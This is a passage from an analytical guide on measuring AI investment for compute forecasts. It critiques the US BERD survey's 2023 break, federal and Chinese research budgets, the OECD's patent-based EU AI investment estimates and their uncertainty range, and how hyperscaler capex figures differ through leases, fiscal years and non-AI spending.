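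For forecasts of computing power, the main problem is that BERD records the costs of rented and purchased chips at different times. A developer that rents more chips reports higher research spending immediately, while a company that buys chips at the end of 2025 spreads the cost over its research figures for the next several years. If developers moved from rented to owned chips, measured AI research spending could fall while their computing power grew. BERD is more useful for finding out what kinds of companies do AI research.

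### The 2023 break

During the 2023 survey, some companies changed how they reported research and removed spending that did not meet the official definition, which excludes activities such as routine product testing, market research and most technical services. NCSES describes the resulting decrease in reported spending as "meaningful" but has not published its size, and it will not revise the figures for 2022 or earlier. The 2023 and 2024 figures are comparable with each other but not with earlier ones.

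Suppose a company reported $100 million of research in 2022, including $15 million that did not qualify. In 2023 it would have reported $120 million under the old practice, but it excludes the $15 million that does not qualify and reports $105 million. The published figures show growth of 5 percent, but spending grew 20 percent under the old practice, and spending on qualifying research grew about 24 percent.

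The break is visible in the national totals. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* shows that, after inflation, total U.S. R&D grew by $40 billion in 2022, $10 billion in 2023 and $26 billion in 2024. Some of the dip in growth could be a real slowdown. Business R&D had grown by 8.7 percent a year over the preceding decade, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $892 Billion in 2022* (2025). At that rate, companies with ten or more employees would have reported about $752 billion in 2023, $30 billion more than they did. The difference roughly indicates how much spending they removed, but only if the underlying growth rate had not changed.

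The effect on the AI line is harder to judge. If some of the spending that companies removed was for AI, the 75 percent increase understates real growth. But after chatbots became popular in late 2022, research managers may have begun to report machine learning work as AI when they had previously reported it only as software, which would make the increase too large. Imputation could bias the figure in either direction. There is little doubt that spending rose, but the rate is uncertain. The St. Louis Fed's *The Changing Face of U.S. Corporate R&D Investment* (2026) describes AI-related research spending as surging, though software and biotechnology still dominate.

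A forecast that extrapolates the series is very sensitive to this one year. AI research grew by 34 percent a year from 2020 to 2022. Growth at that rate from the 2023 level gives $156 billion in 2026, while growth at 75 percent gives $348 billion. A cautious forecast would use the growth rates before and after 2023 and leave out the one that spans it, but this currently leaves little recent data.

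In 2022 Britain's Office for National Statistics raised its estimates of business research by more than half, after concluding that its survey had underrepresented small companies. A forecaster who compared an old figure with a new one would have seen an apparent boom in research, just as someone who compares American totals for 2022 and 2023 sees an apparent slump.

### Government AI research budgets

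Federal spending on AI research is reported separately, in an annual supplement to the president's budget. The supplement is published by NITRD, a program that coordinates computing research across federal agencies, and AI research is one of its 13 categories. The fiscal 2023 edition put federal research on information technology at $9.6 billion, $1.8 billion (23 percent) more than the previous year's request. GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement* attributes the rise mainly to the Defense Department, which had started to report its AI research. Federal Budget IQ (2023) adds that the supplement included all of the department's unclassified programs for the first time.

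Most of the increase therefore reflects wider coverage, so it is poor evidence of whether government spending rose. The total still excludes classified research. The supplement also mixes stages of the budget, with actual spending for 2021, enacted amounts for 2022 and requested amounts for 2023. Calculating growth from an actual figure to a request counts money that Congress may never approve as if agencies had spent it.

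BERD provides a partial check on the federal figures. In 2023, companies reported $2.4 billion of AI research paid for by others, including federal agencies, private customers and foreign parent companies. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, federal agencies paid companies less than $2.4 billion for AI research that year. Agencies also fund universities and government laboratories, which BERD does not cover. Adding the whole federal AI budget to the BERD total would count federal contracts with companies twice.

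### Chinese public spending on AI research

China's official figures do not separate AI research either. *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), the annual bulletin of the National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局), reports total research spending of 3.93 trillion yuan in 2025, up 8.2 percent, and government spending on science and technology of 1.32 trillion yuan, up 4.4 percent. The two totals overlap because government money pays for some of the research. The bulletin breaks research spending down by type, industry and province, but not by technology.

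Estimates of Chinese public AI research therefore rest on an assumed or inferred AI share. In the best-known attempt, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2019 that the Chinese government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. Its analysts worked from public sources and called their findings provisional. The estimate was much lower than the tens of billions that some American commentators had assumed.

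The 2025 totals can be used to test newer claims in a similar way. China's government spent $188 billion on science and technology that year, at about seven yuan to the dollar. If someone claimed that $50 billion of public money went to AI research, that would be more than a quarter of the science budget. By comparison, AI accounted for 9 percent of business research in the United States in 2023. The $50 billion might still be right for a broader total that included computing centers or government investment funds, but that total would not be a measure of research spending.

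The same totals are not enough for a precise estimate. An AI share of 1 percent would give about $2 billion and a share of 10 percent about $19 billion, and the bulletin gives no basis for choosing between them. A forecaster also cannot scale up the 2018 estimate in line with the science budget, because that assumes a constant AI share, and in American business research the share more than doubled between 2020 and 2023.

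Local governments provided 66 percent of China's public science spending in 2025, so an estimate based only on central ministries' programs could miss most of the money. Companies performed 77 percent of all Chinese research, but what they spend on AI from their own funds is not public spending, however closely they work with the government.

Differences in how hardware is counted also complicate comparisons with the United States. The Chinese bulletin defines research spending as everything actually spent on research during the year, which suggests that a machine's full cost counts when the laboratory buys it. BERD instead counts the cost gradually, as depreciation. If so, a Chinese laboratory that bought the 100 racks in the earlier example would report the full $450 million in the first year, while an American one would report $45 million for the same six months of use. NCSES publishes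 tables of total business research adjusted for international comparisons, which are safer to use than the headline figures.

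## Using the OECD's country estimates of AI investment

When companies are not surveyed about AI, analysts have to assume that some share of a larger total went to it, as they do with China's science budget. The most systematic attempt to do this across countries is *Advancing the measurement of investments in artificial intelligence* (Fonteneau, Mollins and colleagues, 2025), an OECD working paper prepared with the European Commission. It estimates that the European Union invested €257 billion in AI in 2023. A closely related method had given no more than €16 billion for 2020. Most of the sixteenfold difference comes from the AI shares the researchers assumed, although spending on AI surely grew in those three years.

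### How the method works

For each country, the authors take total spending on ten items, multiply each total by an AI intensity coefficient and add up the results:

AI investment = (S₁ × k₁) + (S₂ × k₂) + … + (S₁₀ × k₁₀)

Here S is the country's total spending on an item, and k is the estimated share of it that is for AI. Most of the totals come from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Research, computer hardware, software and databases, and telecommunications equipment are assets that national accounts already count as investment. Three items concern skills: the pay of specialists in information and communication technology (ICT), the pay of university teachers, and corporate training. The others are organizational capital, brand and design, whose totals come from an academic database of intangible investment.

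Nobody measures the AI shares directly, so the OECD's estimates rely on two assumptions. The first is that demand for technology matches supply, so if a fifth of the software products on the market include AI, a fifth of what companies spend on software goes to AI. The second is that patents reflect supply, so if 15 percent of software patents involve AI, AI makes up about 15 percent of the value of the software on sale. The second assumption gives a patent on a minor feature the same weight as a patent behind a best-selling product.

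Germany, the largest investor in the results, illustrates how the AI estimates, coefficients and spending totals are related. The estimates and coefficients below are the published figures for 2023. Dividing each estimate by its coefficient gives the approximate spending total.

| Item | Total spending | AI intensity coefficient | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of ICT specialists | €128 billion | 0.243 (university places in programs with AI content, divided by ICT specialists with degrees) | €31.1 billion |
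| Research and development | €123 billion | 0.088 (average of AI's share of patents, 0.025, and of research publications, 0.151) | €10.8 billion |
| Software and databases | €30 billion | 0.205 (AI patents divided by ICT patents) | €6.1 billion |
| Telecommunications equipment | €14 billion | 0.205 (same) | €3.0 billion |
| Computer hardware | €11 billion | 0.205 (same) | €2.3 billion |
| Organizational capital, design, brand and training | €237 billion | 0.025 (AI patents divided by all patents) | €5.9 billion |
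| Pay of university teachers | €35 billion | 0.002 (AI programs divided by all programs) | €0.1 billion |
| **Total** | | | **€59.2 billion** |

Pay for ICT specialists makes up more than half of the German total. The OECD had no country data on how many of these specialists work on AI, so it used the number of university places in programs with AI content in the 2020–21 academic year. That number is closer to a count of students who could take an AI course than of employees who build AI systems. By this measure, AI accounts for 24 percent of ICT pay in Germany and 57 percent in Romania.

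The research estimate depends mostly on publications. AI's share of German publications is six times its share of German patents, so publications account for about 86 percent of the averaged coefficient. Academics publish far more readily than companies do, but the estimate uses the same average for corporate and public research.

The method counts some wages twice, because investment in own-account software consists mainly of programmers' pay. It multiplies programmers' whole salaries by the specialist coefficient and software investment by the patent coefficient, then adds the two results without removing the overlap. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of investment is broader than gross fixed capital formation, but argue that AI is still so immature that all of the specialists' work can count as investment.

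Comparing Germany with France shows how easy it is to misinterpret the country results. The French estimate for AI software and databases is €18.9 billion, three times Germany's. The authors attribute this to France's AI startups, but nothing in the calculation reflects startups. The French coefficient is 0.207, almost the same as the German one, and the difference comes from total software investment, which is about €91 billion in the French accounts and €30 billion in the German ones.

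### The results for 2023

| Category | AI investment in the EU | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | €105 billion | 41% |
| Data and equipment (hardware, software and databases, telecommunications) | €95 billion | 37% |
| Research and development | €33 billion | 13% |
| Organizational capital, brand and design | €23 billion | 9% |
| **Total** | **€257 billion** | **100%** |

The published range is €220 billion to €294 billion. The €105 billion for "skills" is mostly the pay of ICT specialists (€101 billion) rather than education. Training makes up less than €4 billion and university teaching €0.3 billion.

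The authors attribute €188 billion to the private sector and €69 billion to the public sector. They define the public sector as the public administration, education and health industries, so a private hospital counts as public. Pay for ICT specialists makes up €48 billion of the public total, or about 70 percent, compared with €53 billion in the private sector. It would be surprising if governments, schools and hospitals spent nearly as much on these specialists as all other employers together. The paper describes separate labor costs for the two sectors but no separate counts of specialists. If the authors multiplied both labor costs by the same number of people, they counted every specialist twice, and the €257 billion total is about €50 billion too high. The published description does not settle the question, so a forecaster who needs the public-private split would have to ask the authors.

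For countries outside the EU, the paper covers only research and the three kinds of data and equipment. On that basis, the United States invested €314 billion in 2023, including €162 billion in software and databases and €90 billion in research. Britain invested €28 billion and Canada €24 billion. The European total of €257 billion is not comparable with these figures because it also includes skills, organizational capital, brand and design. The comparable European total is €129 billion, so the American total is 2.4 times as large.

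### Why an earlier estimate was so much lower

The method comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which published it in 2020 in *Estimating investments in General Purpose Technologies*. In *AI Watch*, Evas, Sipinen and colleagues (2022) used a later version to estimate that the EU invested between €12.7 billion and €16 billion in AI in 2020.

Differences in scope explain almost none of the gap between the two estimates, since both cover the same 27 countries and the same ten items, including wages. Their coefficients, however, are very different.

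| Coefficient | Joint Research Centre, average | OECD paper, average |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of ICT patents, for hardware, software and telecommunications | 1.3% | 27.9% |
| AI share of ICT specialists | 1.1% | 15.6% |
| AI share of all patents, for training, brand, design and organizational capital | 0.2% | 3.1% |
| AI share of all patents, for research | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| AI share of university programs | 2.7% | 0.4% |

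The difference between the two estimates is easiest to break down for data and equipment. The upper estimate by Evas and colleagues was €4.6 billion for 2020, and the OECD paper has €95 billion for 2023, 21 times as much. Dividing the estimates by their coefficients gives total spending on these items, for AI and everything else, of about €350 billion in 2020 and €440 billion in 2023. (The second total leaves out Slovenia, whose coefficient is zero.) Total spending therefore rose by about a quarter, while the average coefficient is more than 16 times as high. Applying the older coefficient of 1.3 percent to the 2023 spending would give less than €6 billion.

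Part of the rise in the coefficient could be real, because Evas and colleagues used patents from 2010 to 2018 and the OECD paper uses 2021. But the OECD's series for data and equipment begins at about €20 billion in 2015, in the middle of the earlier period. Total spending on these items was probably no higher in 2015 than the €350 billion of 2020, so the OECD coefficient for 2015 was probably at least about 6 percent, more than four times the older one. The difference in dates cannot explain that part of the gap. The Joint Research Centre searched patents for a list of AI terms, while the OECD uses patent classification codes as well as keywords and counts only international applications.

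Even estimates by the same institution can change a lot. An earlier edition of the Joint Research Centre's *AI Watch* put the EU's AI investment in 2019 at €7.9 billion to €9 billion. The growth rates in the 2022 edition imply €10.6 billion to €12.5 billion for 2019, about a third more, after the researchers added publications to the research coefficient. The earlier edition projected €22.4 billion for 2025 if growth continued, and the 2022 edition projected more than €30 billion.

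### Comparing the American figure with the US survey

The OECD's €90 billion estimate of American AI research is equivalent to $97 billion at the average 2023 exchange rate of about $1.08 to the euro. That is about 50% more than the $64.8 billion of business AI research that NCSES reported for 2023 from its BERD survey.

Most of that gap comes from a difference in scope. The OECD paper's estimate of American AI research includes the public sector, which makes up 26 percent of the total and which the business survey does not cover. The private part is about $72 billion, 11 percent above the survey figure. Both figures are for 2023, so the year doesn't explain the remaining difference, which is small enough to come from the exclusion of tiny companies or from the definition of AI.

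The older coefficients did much worse on the same test. Evas and colleagues put private AI research in the United States at €6.8 billion in 2020, or about $8 billion. The survey's figure for that year was $20.6 billion, more than two and a half times as much. The OECD's higher coefficients therefore seem more accurate for research.

The agreement in 2023 might still be partly luck. The survey figure rose 75 percent that year, so an estimate that changed slowly and was about right in 2023 would have been far too high in 2022. The OECD paper has no American figure for 2022, but its series for European AI research rose only 12.7 percent from 2019 to 2023. The survey is also an uncertain standard because its AI figure is based on incomplete answers.

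The survey can't be used to check the other items, which make up most of the OECD's totals. The estimate for computer hardware can be roughly compared with total business investment in computers. The OECD paper estimates that American AI investment in computers was €31.5 billion in 2023, or about $34 billion. That would be 23 percent of the $149 billion that American businesses invested in computers that year. Because this total was lower than in 2022, counting only spending above an old trend gives an estimate of zero. The true figure is probably between these two estimates, because companies were already buying AI servers while they cut back on other machines.

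### Where the coefficients break down

Lithuania's coefficient for hardware, software and telecommunications equipment is 1.333. The country spent about €2.1 billion on these items in 2023, so the estimated AI portion is €2.8 billion. A share above 100 percent is possible because Fonteneau and colleagues identify AI patents and ICT patents by separate rules, so some AI patents fall outside the ICT group. They mention this in a note under their summary of the coefficients but do not cap the values at 1.

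Small patent counts make the problem worse. Many smaller countries have coefficients that look like simple fractions, such as 0.5 for Croatia and Hungary, 0.333 for Bulgaria and Malta, and 0.25 for Latvia, which suggests that some of the counts are very low. If Lithuania's 1.333 came from four AI patents and three ICT patents, one fewer AI patent would cut the national estimate of AI investment by about €700 million, or 18 percent.

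Slovenia, Slovakia and Romania had no AI patents in the data, so the method assumes that they spent nothing on AI hardware or software. Slovenia also has a coefficient of zero for ICT specialists. Its estimated total is €69 million, nearly all of it for research, compared with €1.2 billion for neighboring Croatia. Evas and colleagues warned that most of the zeros in their own coefficients reflected missing data. The method also estimates that AI specialists in Romania receive 57 percent of ICT pay, which contradicts its assumption that their employers buy no AI software.

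These results arise because the method assumes that demand mirrors supply within each country. Lithuanian and Latvian companies choose from much the same servers and software, made largely elsewhere, but the method assumes that AI accounts for 133 percent of such spending in Lithuania and 25 percent in Latvia. Patents filed by local inventors are a poor guide to what local companies buy. The Joint Research Centre avoided this problem by using the same worldwide patent share for every country, although that share was probably too low. Fonteneau and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates would not capture imported ICT services well.

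The coefficients also distort changes over time. In the OECD series, AI investment in data and equipment fell in 2023, which the paper attributes largely to a lower share of AI patents. The latest patent data are from 2021, so purchases made after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could not affect the AI share. A forecaster who took the series at face value would conclude that Europe cut its AI spending in 2023.

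The earlier growth is equally doubtful. Between 2019 and 2023 the estimates rose by 142 percent for software, 107 percent for computer hardware and 154 percent for telecommunications equipment. The paper suggests causes such as purchases of AI chips and the building of 5G networks. But total spending on these items grew by only about a quarter between 2020 and 2023, so a rising patent share must explain most of the increase. The three items also share one coefficient in each country, which helps explain why they all more than doubled.

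### The published range is too narrow

The range of €220 billion to €294 billion comes from varying the coefficients. For each coefficient, the authors calculate the standard deviation across countries, then multiply every country's coefficient by one plus that number for the high scenario and by one minus it for the low scenario.

This procedure treats the standard deviation of a share as a percentage change, but it is itself a share and has to be divided by the mean first. The published coefficients for hardware, software and telecommunications equipment have a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.27, so one standard deviation is 97 percent of the mean. The procedure uses it as if it were 27 percent, and the published range for this category is plus or minus 25 percent. The result also depends on the unit, which it would not do under a sound method. If the same coefficients were written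 as percentages, 28 and 27 instead of 0.28 and 0.27, the formula would multiply each one by 28 in the high scenario and by −26 in the low one.

Recalculating all the main coefficients from the published country values gives these results:

| Items | AI investment | Mean coefficient | Standard deviation | Variation under the authors' formula | One standard deviation relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
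| Hardware, software, telecommunications | €95 billion | 0.279 | 0.271 | ±27% | ±97% |
| Pay of ICT specialists | €101 billion | 0.156 | 0.116 | ±12% | ±74% |
| Research and development | €33 billion | 0.085 | 0.017 | ±2% | ±20% |
| Training, brand, design, organizational capital | €27 billion | 0.031 | 0.023 | ±2% | ±76% |
| **Effect on the total** | **€257 billion** | | | **±€39 billion** | **±€195 billion** |

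The paper's formula gives about plus or minus €39 billion, close to the published €37 billion, which confirms that the paper used the standard deviations this way. Dividing them by the mean first gives a range of roughly €60 billion to €450 billion. The formula also explains why the paper's range for organizational capital, brand and design is so small. Their coefficients vary a great deal between countries, but the standard deviation is small because the coefficients themselves are small.

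The wider range, €60 billion to €450 billion, is not a confidence interval either. Both ranges assume that the differences between countries show how uncertain the coefficients are, and that the coefficients are all too high or all too low together. The wider range is too wide for these errors, because countries really do differ and some errors would cancel out in the EU total. But it leaves out any error that affects every country alike, such as too broad a definition of an AI patent. The Joint Research Centre's result lies far below even the wider range.

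### The authors' defense

Fonteneau and colleagues present their results as broad estimates and identify the one-for-one link between patents and spending as a weakness with large effects. They defend the baseline mainly with a second calculation that uses different coefficients. It averages the patent share with the share of AI specialists for equipment, with the share of AI degree programs for organizational capital, brand and design, and with the share of AI publications for training. The EU total falls by 6 percent, to €242 billion, and they find the ranking of countries fairly stable.

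The 6 percent difference is weak evidence that the total is insensitive to the choice of coefficients. The second calculation leaves the coefficients for specialists' pay, research and university teaching unchanged, and these items make up 53 percent of the total. The rest falls by 13 percent overall, with organizational capital, brand and design together falling by 43 percent and training more than tripling. The alternative coefficient for equipment also uses the share of AI specialists, which is about 15 times as high as the Joint Research Centre's. A test with low coefficients would have changed the total much more.

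The ranking is stable at the top mainly because big economies spend more on everything. Germany and France come first and second in both calculations, and the same five countries lead. For individual countries the changes can be large:

| Country | Baseline | With alternative coefficients | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €59.2 billion | €61.8 billion | +4% |
| France | €44.1 billion | €36.7 billion | −17% |
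| Netherlands | €24.3 billion | €19.5 billion | −20% |
| Italy | €21.2 billion | €23.7 billion | +11% |
| Greece | €6.6 billion | €4.3 billion | −35% |
| Lithuania | €3.9 billion | €2.5 billion | −36% |
| Romania | €3.8 billion | €6.7 billion | +77% |

The OECD issued a corrected version of the paper in October 2025. It added the Netherlands to the leading investors named in the summary, rounded the American research figure to €90 billion and fixed the name of the data and equipment category. The corrections didn't change any coefficient, any estimate or the range. The main text still places Poland third, behind Germany and France, although the country table puts the Netherlands and Italy ahead of it. The text also puts British AI research at about €10 billion, twice the figure in the table. Anyone who quotes the paper should take numbers from the tables.

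As of mid-2026, the OECD's latest estimates were for 2023. The OECD describes the method as experimental and plans to add 2024 and 2025 once the underlying data are complete. It is also considering better coefficients and a separate account of imports and exports, which might fix the Lithuanian problem. If it changes the coefficients, the new figures will not be comparable with the old ones unless it also recalculates 2023.

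### What the estimates can be used for

European institutions already use the estimates to judge policy. The EU set a target of €20 billion of AI investment a year by 2030, and the OECD's *What gets measured gets managed* concludes that the EU had largely met it by 2023. Evas and colleagues had put the EU at 64 to 80 percent of the target in 2020. The Commission adopted the target in 2018, long before the OECD's broader coefficients existed, so the OECD's estimate of €257 billion for the EU mostly reflects a change in the measure. The OECD expects its estimates to become a main data source for the European AI Observatory, which the Commission plans to use to monitor AI across the economy.

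Little other data exists to check the OECD's estimates against. In *From frameworks to factories*, a study of EU funding for AI, Warso and Keseru (2026) found no consistent EU-wide method of labeling AI spending. The €200 billion investment target that the EU announced in February 2025 is not comparable with the OECD's €257 billion, which is an estimate for a single year and includes large amounts of ordinary salaries.

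The estimates are better suited to rough comparisons between large economies. Evas and colleagues found that the United States invested 2.0 times as much as the EU in research, data and equipment together in 2020. The OECD paper's estimates give a similar ratio of 2.4 for 2023, although the amounts are 14 to 17 times as high. This similarity is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because both ratios largely reflect how much each economy spends on technology and research of any kind. Fonteneau and colleagues also note that patent rules differ more between the EU and other countries than within the EU.

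Comparisons between small countries are unreliable, as are comparisons per person. Ireland has the highest AI investment per person in the EU, at more than €1,600, and research makes up half of its total. In the earlier study, Evas and colleagues linked Ireland's high figures to multinational companies that move assets or sales proceeds to their Irish subsidiaries.

Most of the €257 billion is irrelevant to a forecast of computing power. The closest item is computer hardware, at €15 billion, or 6 percent of the total. That is 22 percent of the roughly €69 billion the EU spent on computers of all kinds in 2023. Both the estimates and the coefficients are published, so a forecaster can replace the 22 percent with another share. At the Joint Research Centre's 1.3 percent, AI hardware investment would be €0.9 billion, and at 5 percent it would be €3.5 billion. A forecaster who can estimate the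 share from chip suppliers' sales to European customers would do better to use that estimate than one based on patents.

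## Reading company accounts and funding databases

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent just over $210 billion on capex between July and September 2026, 84 percent more than in the same months of 2025. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported that total on October 30, a month after the quarter ended. Company accounts appear much sooner than research surveys or the OECD's estimates, but companies rarely report how much of their spending is for AI, and each defines capex in its own way.

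### The latest totals and the outlook for 2027

| Company | Capex, July–September 2026 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | At least $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
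| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| **Total** | **$210.2 billion** | **At least $640 billion** | **$720–740 billion** |

The four companies had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to meet their guidance.

Early guidance for 2026 capital spending was too low. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* gave a range of $175–185 billion. The company later raised it to $180–190 billion and then, according to S&P Global (2026), to $195–205 billion in July. Outside forecasts were also too low. In December 2025, IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) reported a consensus of more than $600 billion for five companies, including Oracle. By October 2026, the other four alone planned to spend at least $720 billion.

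None of the four has given a dollar figure for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly." Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely unless the industry deliberately slows down. A chart from the asset manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows analysts' consensus at $777 billion for 2026 and about $1.1 trillion for 2027. That would be growth of about 42 percent, after 87 percent in 2026. The consensus then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion through 2030. This sudden leveling off probably reflects how little work analysts put into distant years, so it is weak evidence that spending will plateau.

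The companies can no longer pay for such increases out of their own earnings. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capex, was $62 billion over the four quarters to September, down 70 percent from a year earlier. It was negative in the latest quarter for every company except Microsoft. Guidance also isn't binding. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in July that if demand changed, the company could slow its purchases of processors, its largest capital cost.

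### Why totals for the same period differ

Some of the differences between totals come from the choice of companies. Fitzgerald's total for four companies is $720–740 billion for 2026, while Vanguard's hyperscaler series shows $777 billion and the forecast that Goldman Sachs started from shows $794 billion. Adding Oracle could plausibly account for most of the gap. Soto and colleagues include both Oracle and CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips. CoreWeave entered the public record only when it listed its shares in 2025, so if a total first includes it that year, some of the growth reflects new disclosure rather than more investment.

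Leases cause a less visible difference. A *finance lease* is a rental that accounting rules treat much like a purchase, usually because it lasts for most of the asset's useful life. An *operating lease* is an ordinary rental. Microsoft includes finance leases in its capex but not operating leases. It also reports the cash it paid for property and equipment in the same quarter, and that figure excludes both kinds of lease.

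| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capex, as the company reports it | $41.0 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Finance leases included in capex | $5.6 billion | $7.4 billion |
| Cash paid for property and equipment | $35.8 billion | $39.4 billion |

The April–June figures come from Microsoft's own earnings call, and those for the next quarter from AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings*, a vendor's summary. In both quarters, capex is about 15 percent higher than cash paid. Subtracting the finance leases from capex does not give the exact cash figure, because companies often pay for equipment after it arrives. 智远同学 (2026) found in *微软，开始收租了*, a Chinese commentary on Microsoft's accounts, that the company's unpaid equipment bills grew from $6.9 billion to $22.6 billion during the 2026 fiscal year.

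The other companies use different definitions. Amazon's $220 billion guidance covers cash spending, but the $78.7 billion for its latest quarter includes finance leases. Meta counts the principal it repays on finance leases each quarter, according to a company statement quoted in Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2025). The $720–740 billion total therefore combines figures that measure different things.

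If a company signs a 15-year finance lease on a data center worth $10 billion, Microsoft's method adds the full $10 billion to capex when the lease starts. Meta's method adds an average of about $0.7 billion a year for 15 years. A data series that counts only cash purchases, such as the one Soto and colleagues use, never includes the lease.

These definitions can explain most discrepancies between published totals. 金融界's *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (2026), a machine-written Chinese news item, cites a broker's total of $165.1 billion for the four companies in the second quarter of 2026. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply about $172 billion. If the broker used Microsoft's cash figure, that would explain $5.2 billion of the $7 billion gap.

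Fiscal years can also mislead. Microsoft's ends in June, so the first-quarter capex of $45.2 billion that Herrera (2026) reports in *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* covers July to September. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion in the first quarter of the calendar year. Its capex for fiscal 2026 was more than $145 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue*. That is $25 billion less than its guidance for calendar 2026.

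Mixing the definitions can greatly distort growth. 智远同学 compares Microsoft's $64.6 billion for fiscal 2025 with its guidance of $190 billion for calendar 2026, which is nearly three times as much. The first figure is cash paid, while the second includes finance leases and covers a period ending 18 months later. With finance leases included, Microsoft spent about $88 billion in fiscal 2025 and $145 billion in fiscal 2026, an increase of about 65 percent.

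### How Microsoft's guidance fell by $20 billion

Microsoft lowered its guidance for calendar 2026 from $190 billion to $175 billion in July and to $170 billion in October. Three-quarters of the total cut came from a change in accounting, which a forecaster could mistake for a loss of confidence.

In July, Microsoft raised its estimate of how long its data centers last from 15 years to 25. Accountants commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least about three-quarters of the building's life. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60 percent of a 25-year one, so many of Microsoft's future leases will count as operating leases, which its capital expenditure figure excludes. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts that the change lowered the company's capital expenditure guidance to about $175 billion but that its plans had not changed.

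The October cut of $5 billion reflected real delays by outside companies in delivering capacity that Microsoft had arranged to use. Microsoft now expects that capacity in the first half of 2027, so the delay will add to next year's growth.

About $25 billion of the original $190 billion reflected higher component prices, according to Huamani's (2026) Associated Press report, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*, so that portion would not have bought extra equipment either.

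### What capex includes besides AI

Amazon is the clearest case because it also runs warehouses and a delivery network. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the property and equipment Amazon had accumulated by the end of 2025. Because these assets built up over many years, that share understates how much of current spending goes to computing. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the latest quarter. Fitzgerald puts the AWS share at more than 73 percent, but his dollar figures work out to 65 percent.

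Most of Amazon's third-quarter increase in capex came from outside the cloud business. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that AWS capex rose from about $43 billion to $51 billion, while capex in the rest of the company rose from about $11 billion to $28 billion. The rest of Amazon accounted for about $16 billion of the four companies' combined $38 billion increase. Some of that money may have gone to AI hardware for Amazon's own products, but a forecaster who attributed the whole increase to AI could be badly wrong.

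Cloud spending isn't all for AI either. Microsoft spent about three-quarters of its latest quarter's capex on short-lived assets, mainly processors, but it does not publish the split between GPUs, which run AI models, and CPUs, which run ordinary software. Hood said that customers increasingly build products that need both. For example, an AI assistant that searches a company's files also uses ordinary storage and databases, which may or may not count as AI spending depending on the definition.

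Alphabet breaks down its spending by type of asset, but it has changed the categories. In July it expected to spend about 60 percent of its 2026 capex on servers and 40 percent on data centers and networking equipment, according to S&P Global. In October it reported that servers and networking equipment made up 65 percent of technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter, and data centers 35 percent. Moving networking equipment from one group to the other could explain the whole change, so the figures don't show that spending shifted toward servers.

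### What capex leaves out

Rented capacity is the largest omission, and it is growing fast. According to 智远同学, Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet started totalled $92.7 billion in June 2025, $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026. The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026), a Reuters report citing a company filing, gives a total of $329.1 billion for June 2026. The increase since March is consistent with the $130 billion of new leases reported in The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026).

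Microsoft's unstarted leases grew by $236 billion in a year when its capex was $145 billion. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because the leases commit Microsoft to rent for up to 20 years, and some depend on conditions that landlords have yet to meet. But fewer of these leases will ever enter capex under the new accounting. From mid-2026 on, Microsoft's capex will probably understate the growth of its computing capacity by more than before.

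Some companies also build through separate financing companies. Meta holds a 20 percent stake in data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that will cost about $41 billion, and will rent the sites from 2028 and 2029. Outside investors are funding the other 80 percent, about $33 billion, which is not included in Meta's capex. Fitzgerald was unsure whether Meta's own share, about $8 billion, is included. Companies normally record an equity stake as a financial investment, which would put the full $41 billion outside capex. Once the rent starts, the accounting treatment depends on the type of lease.

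Alphabet rents capacity from other cloud companies to cover its own shortages, and this rent is a running cost. It also builds AI systems to sell to other companies. It records these as inventory, and Fitzgerald lists their cost as one reason for Alphabet's negative cash flow in the third quarter.

Whether to add these items back depends on the forecast. Alphabet's rented capacity belongs in an estimate of how much computing power Alphabet can use. But adding it to a world total would count the same servers twice if the total already includes the company that owns them.

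### Why worldwide capex is not US investment

Hyperscaler capex covers spending worldwide. Microsoft added 24 data centers on five continents in the latest quarter, according to AlphaSense. Capex also includes land and existing buildings, which add nothing to a country's investment when one business buys them from another.

US investment, however, includes data centers that the hyperscalers do not own. If a property developer builds a data center in Ohio and rents it to Microsoft under an operating lease, the building counts as US investment by the developer but does not appear in Microsoft's capex. Microsoft's accounting change therefore took $15 billion out of its capex guidance without changing US investment.

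Companies also publish the amount they spent in the quarter, while BEA publishes an annual rate. At an annual rate, the four companies' $210 billion is $841 billion. Comparing the $210 billion directly with BEA's $326 billion for computers at the end of 2025 would greatly overstate how much the rest of the economy spends on computers.

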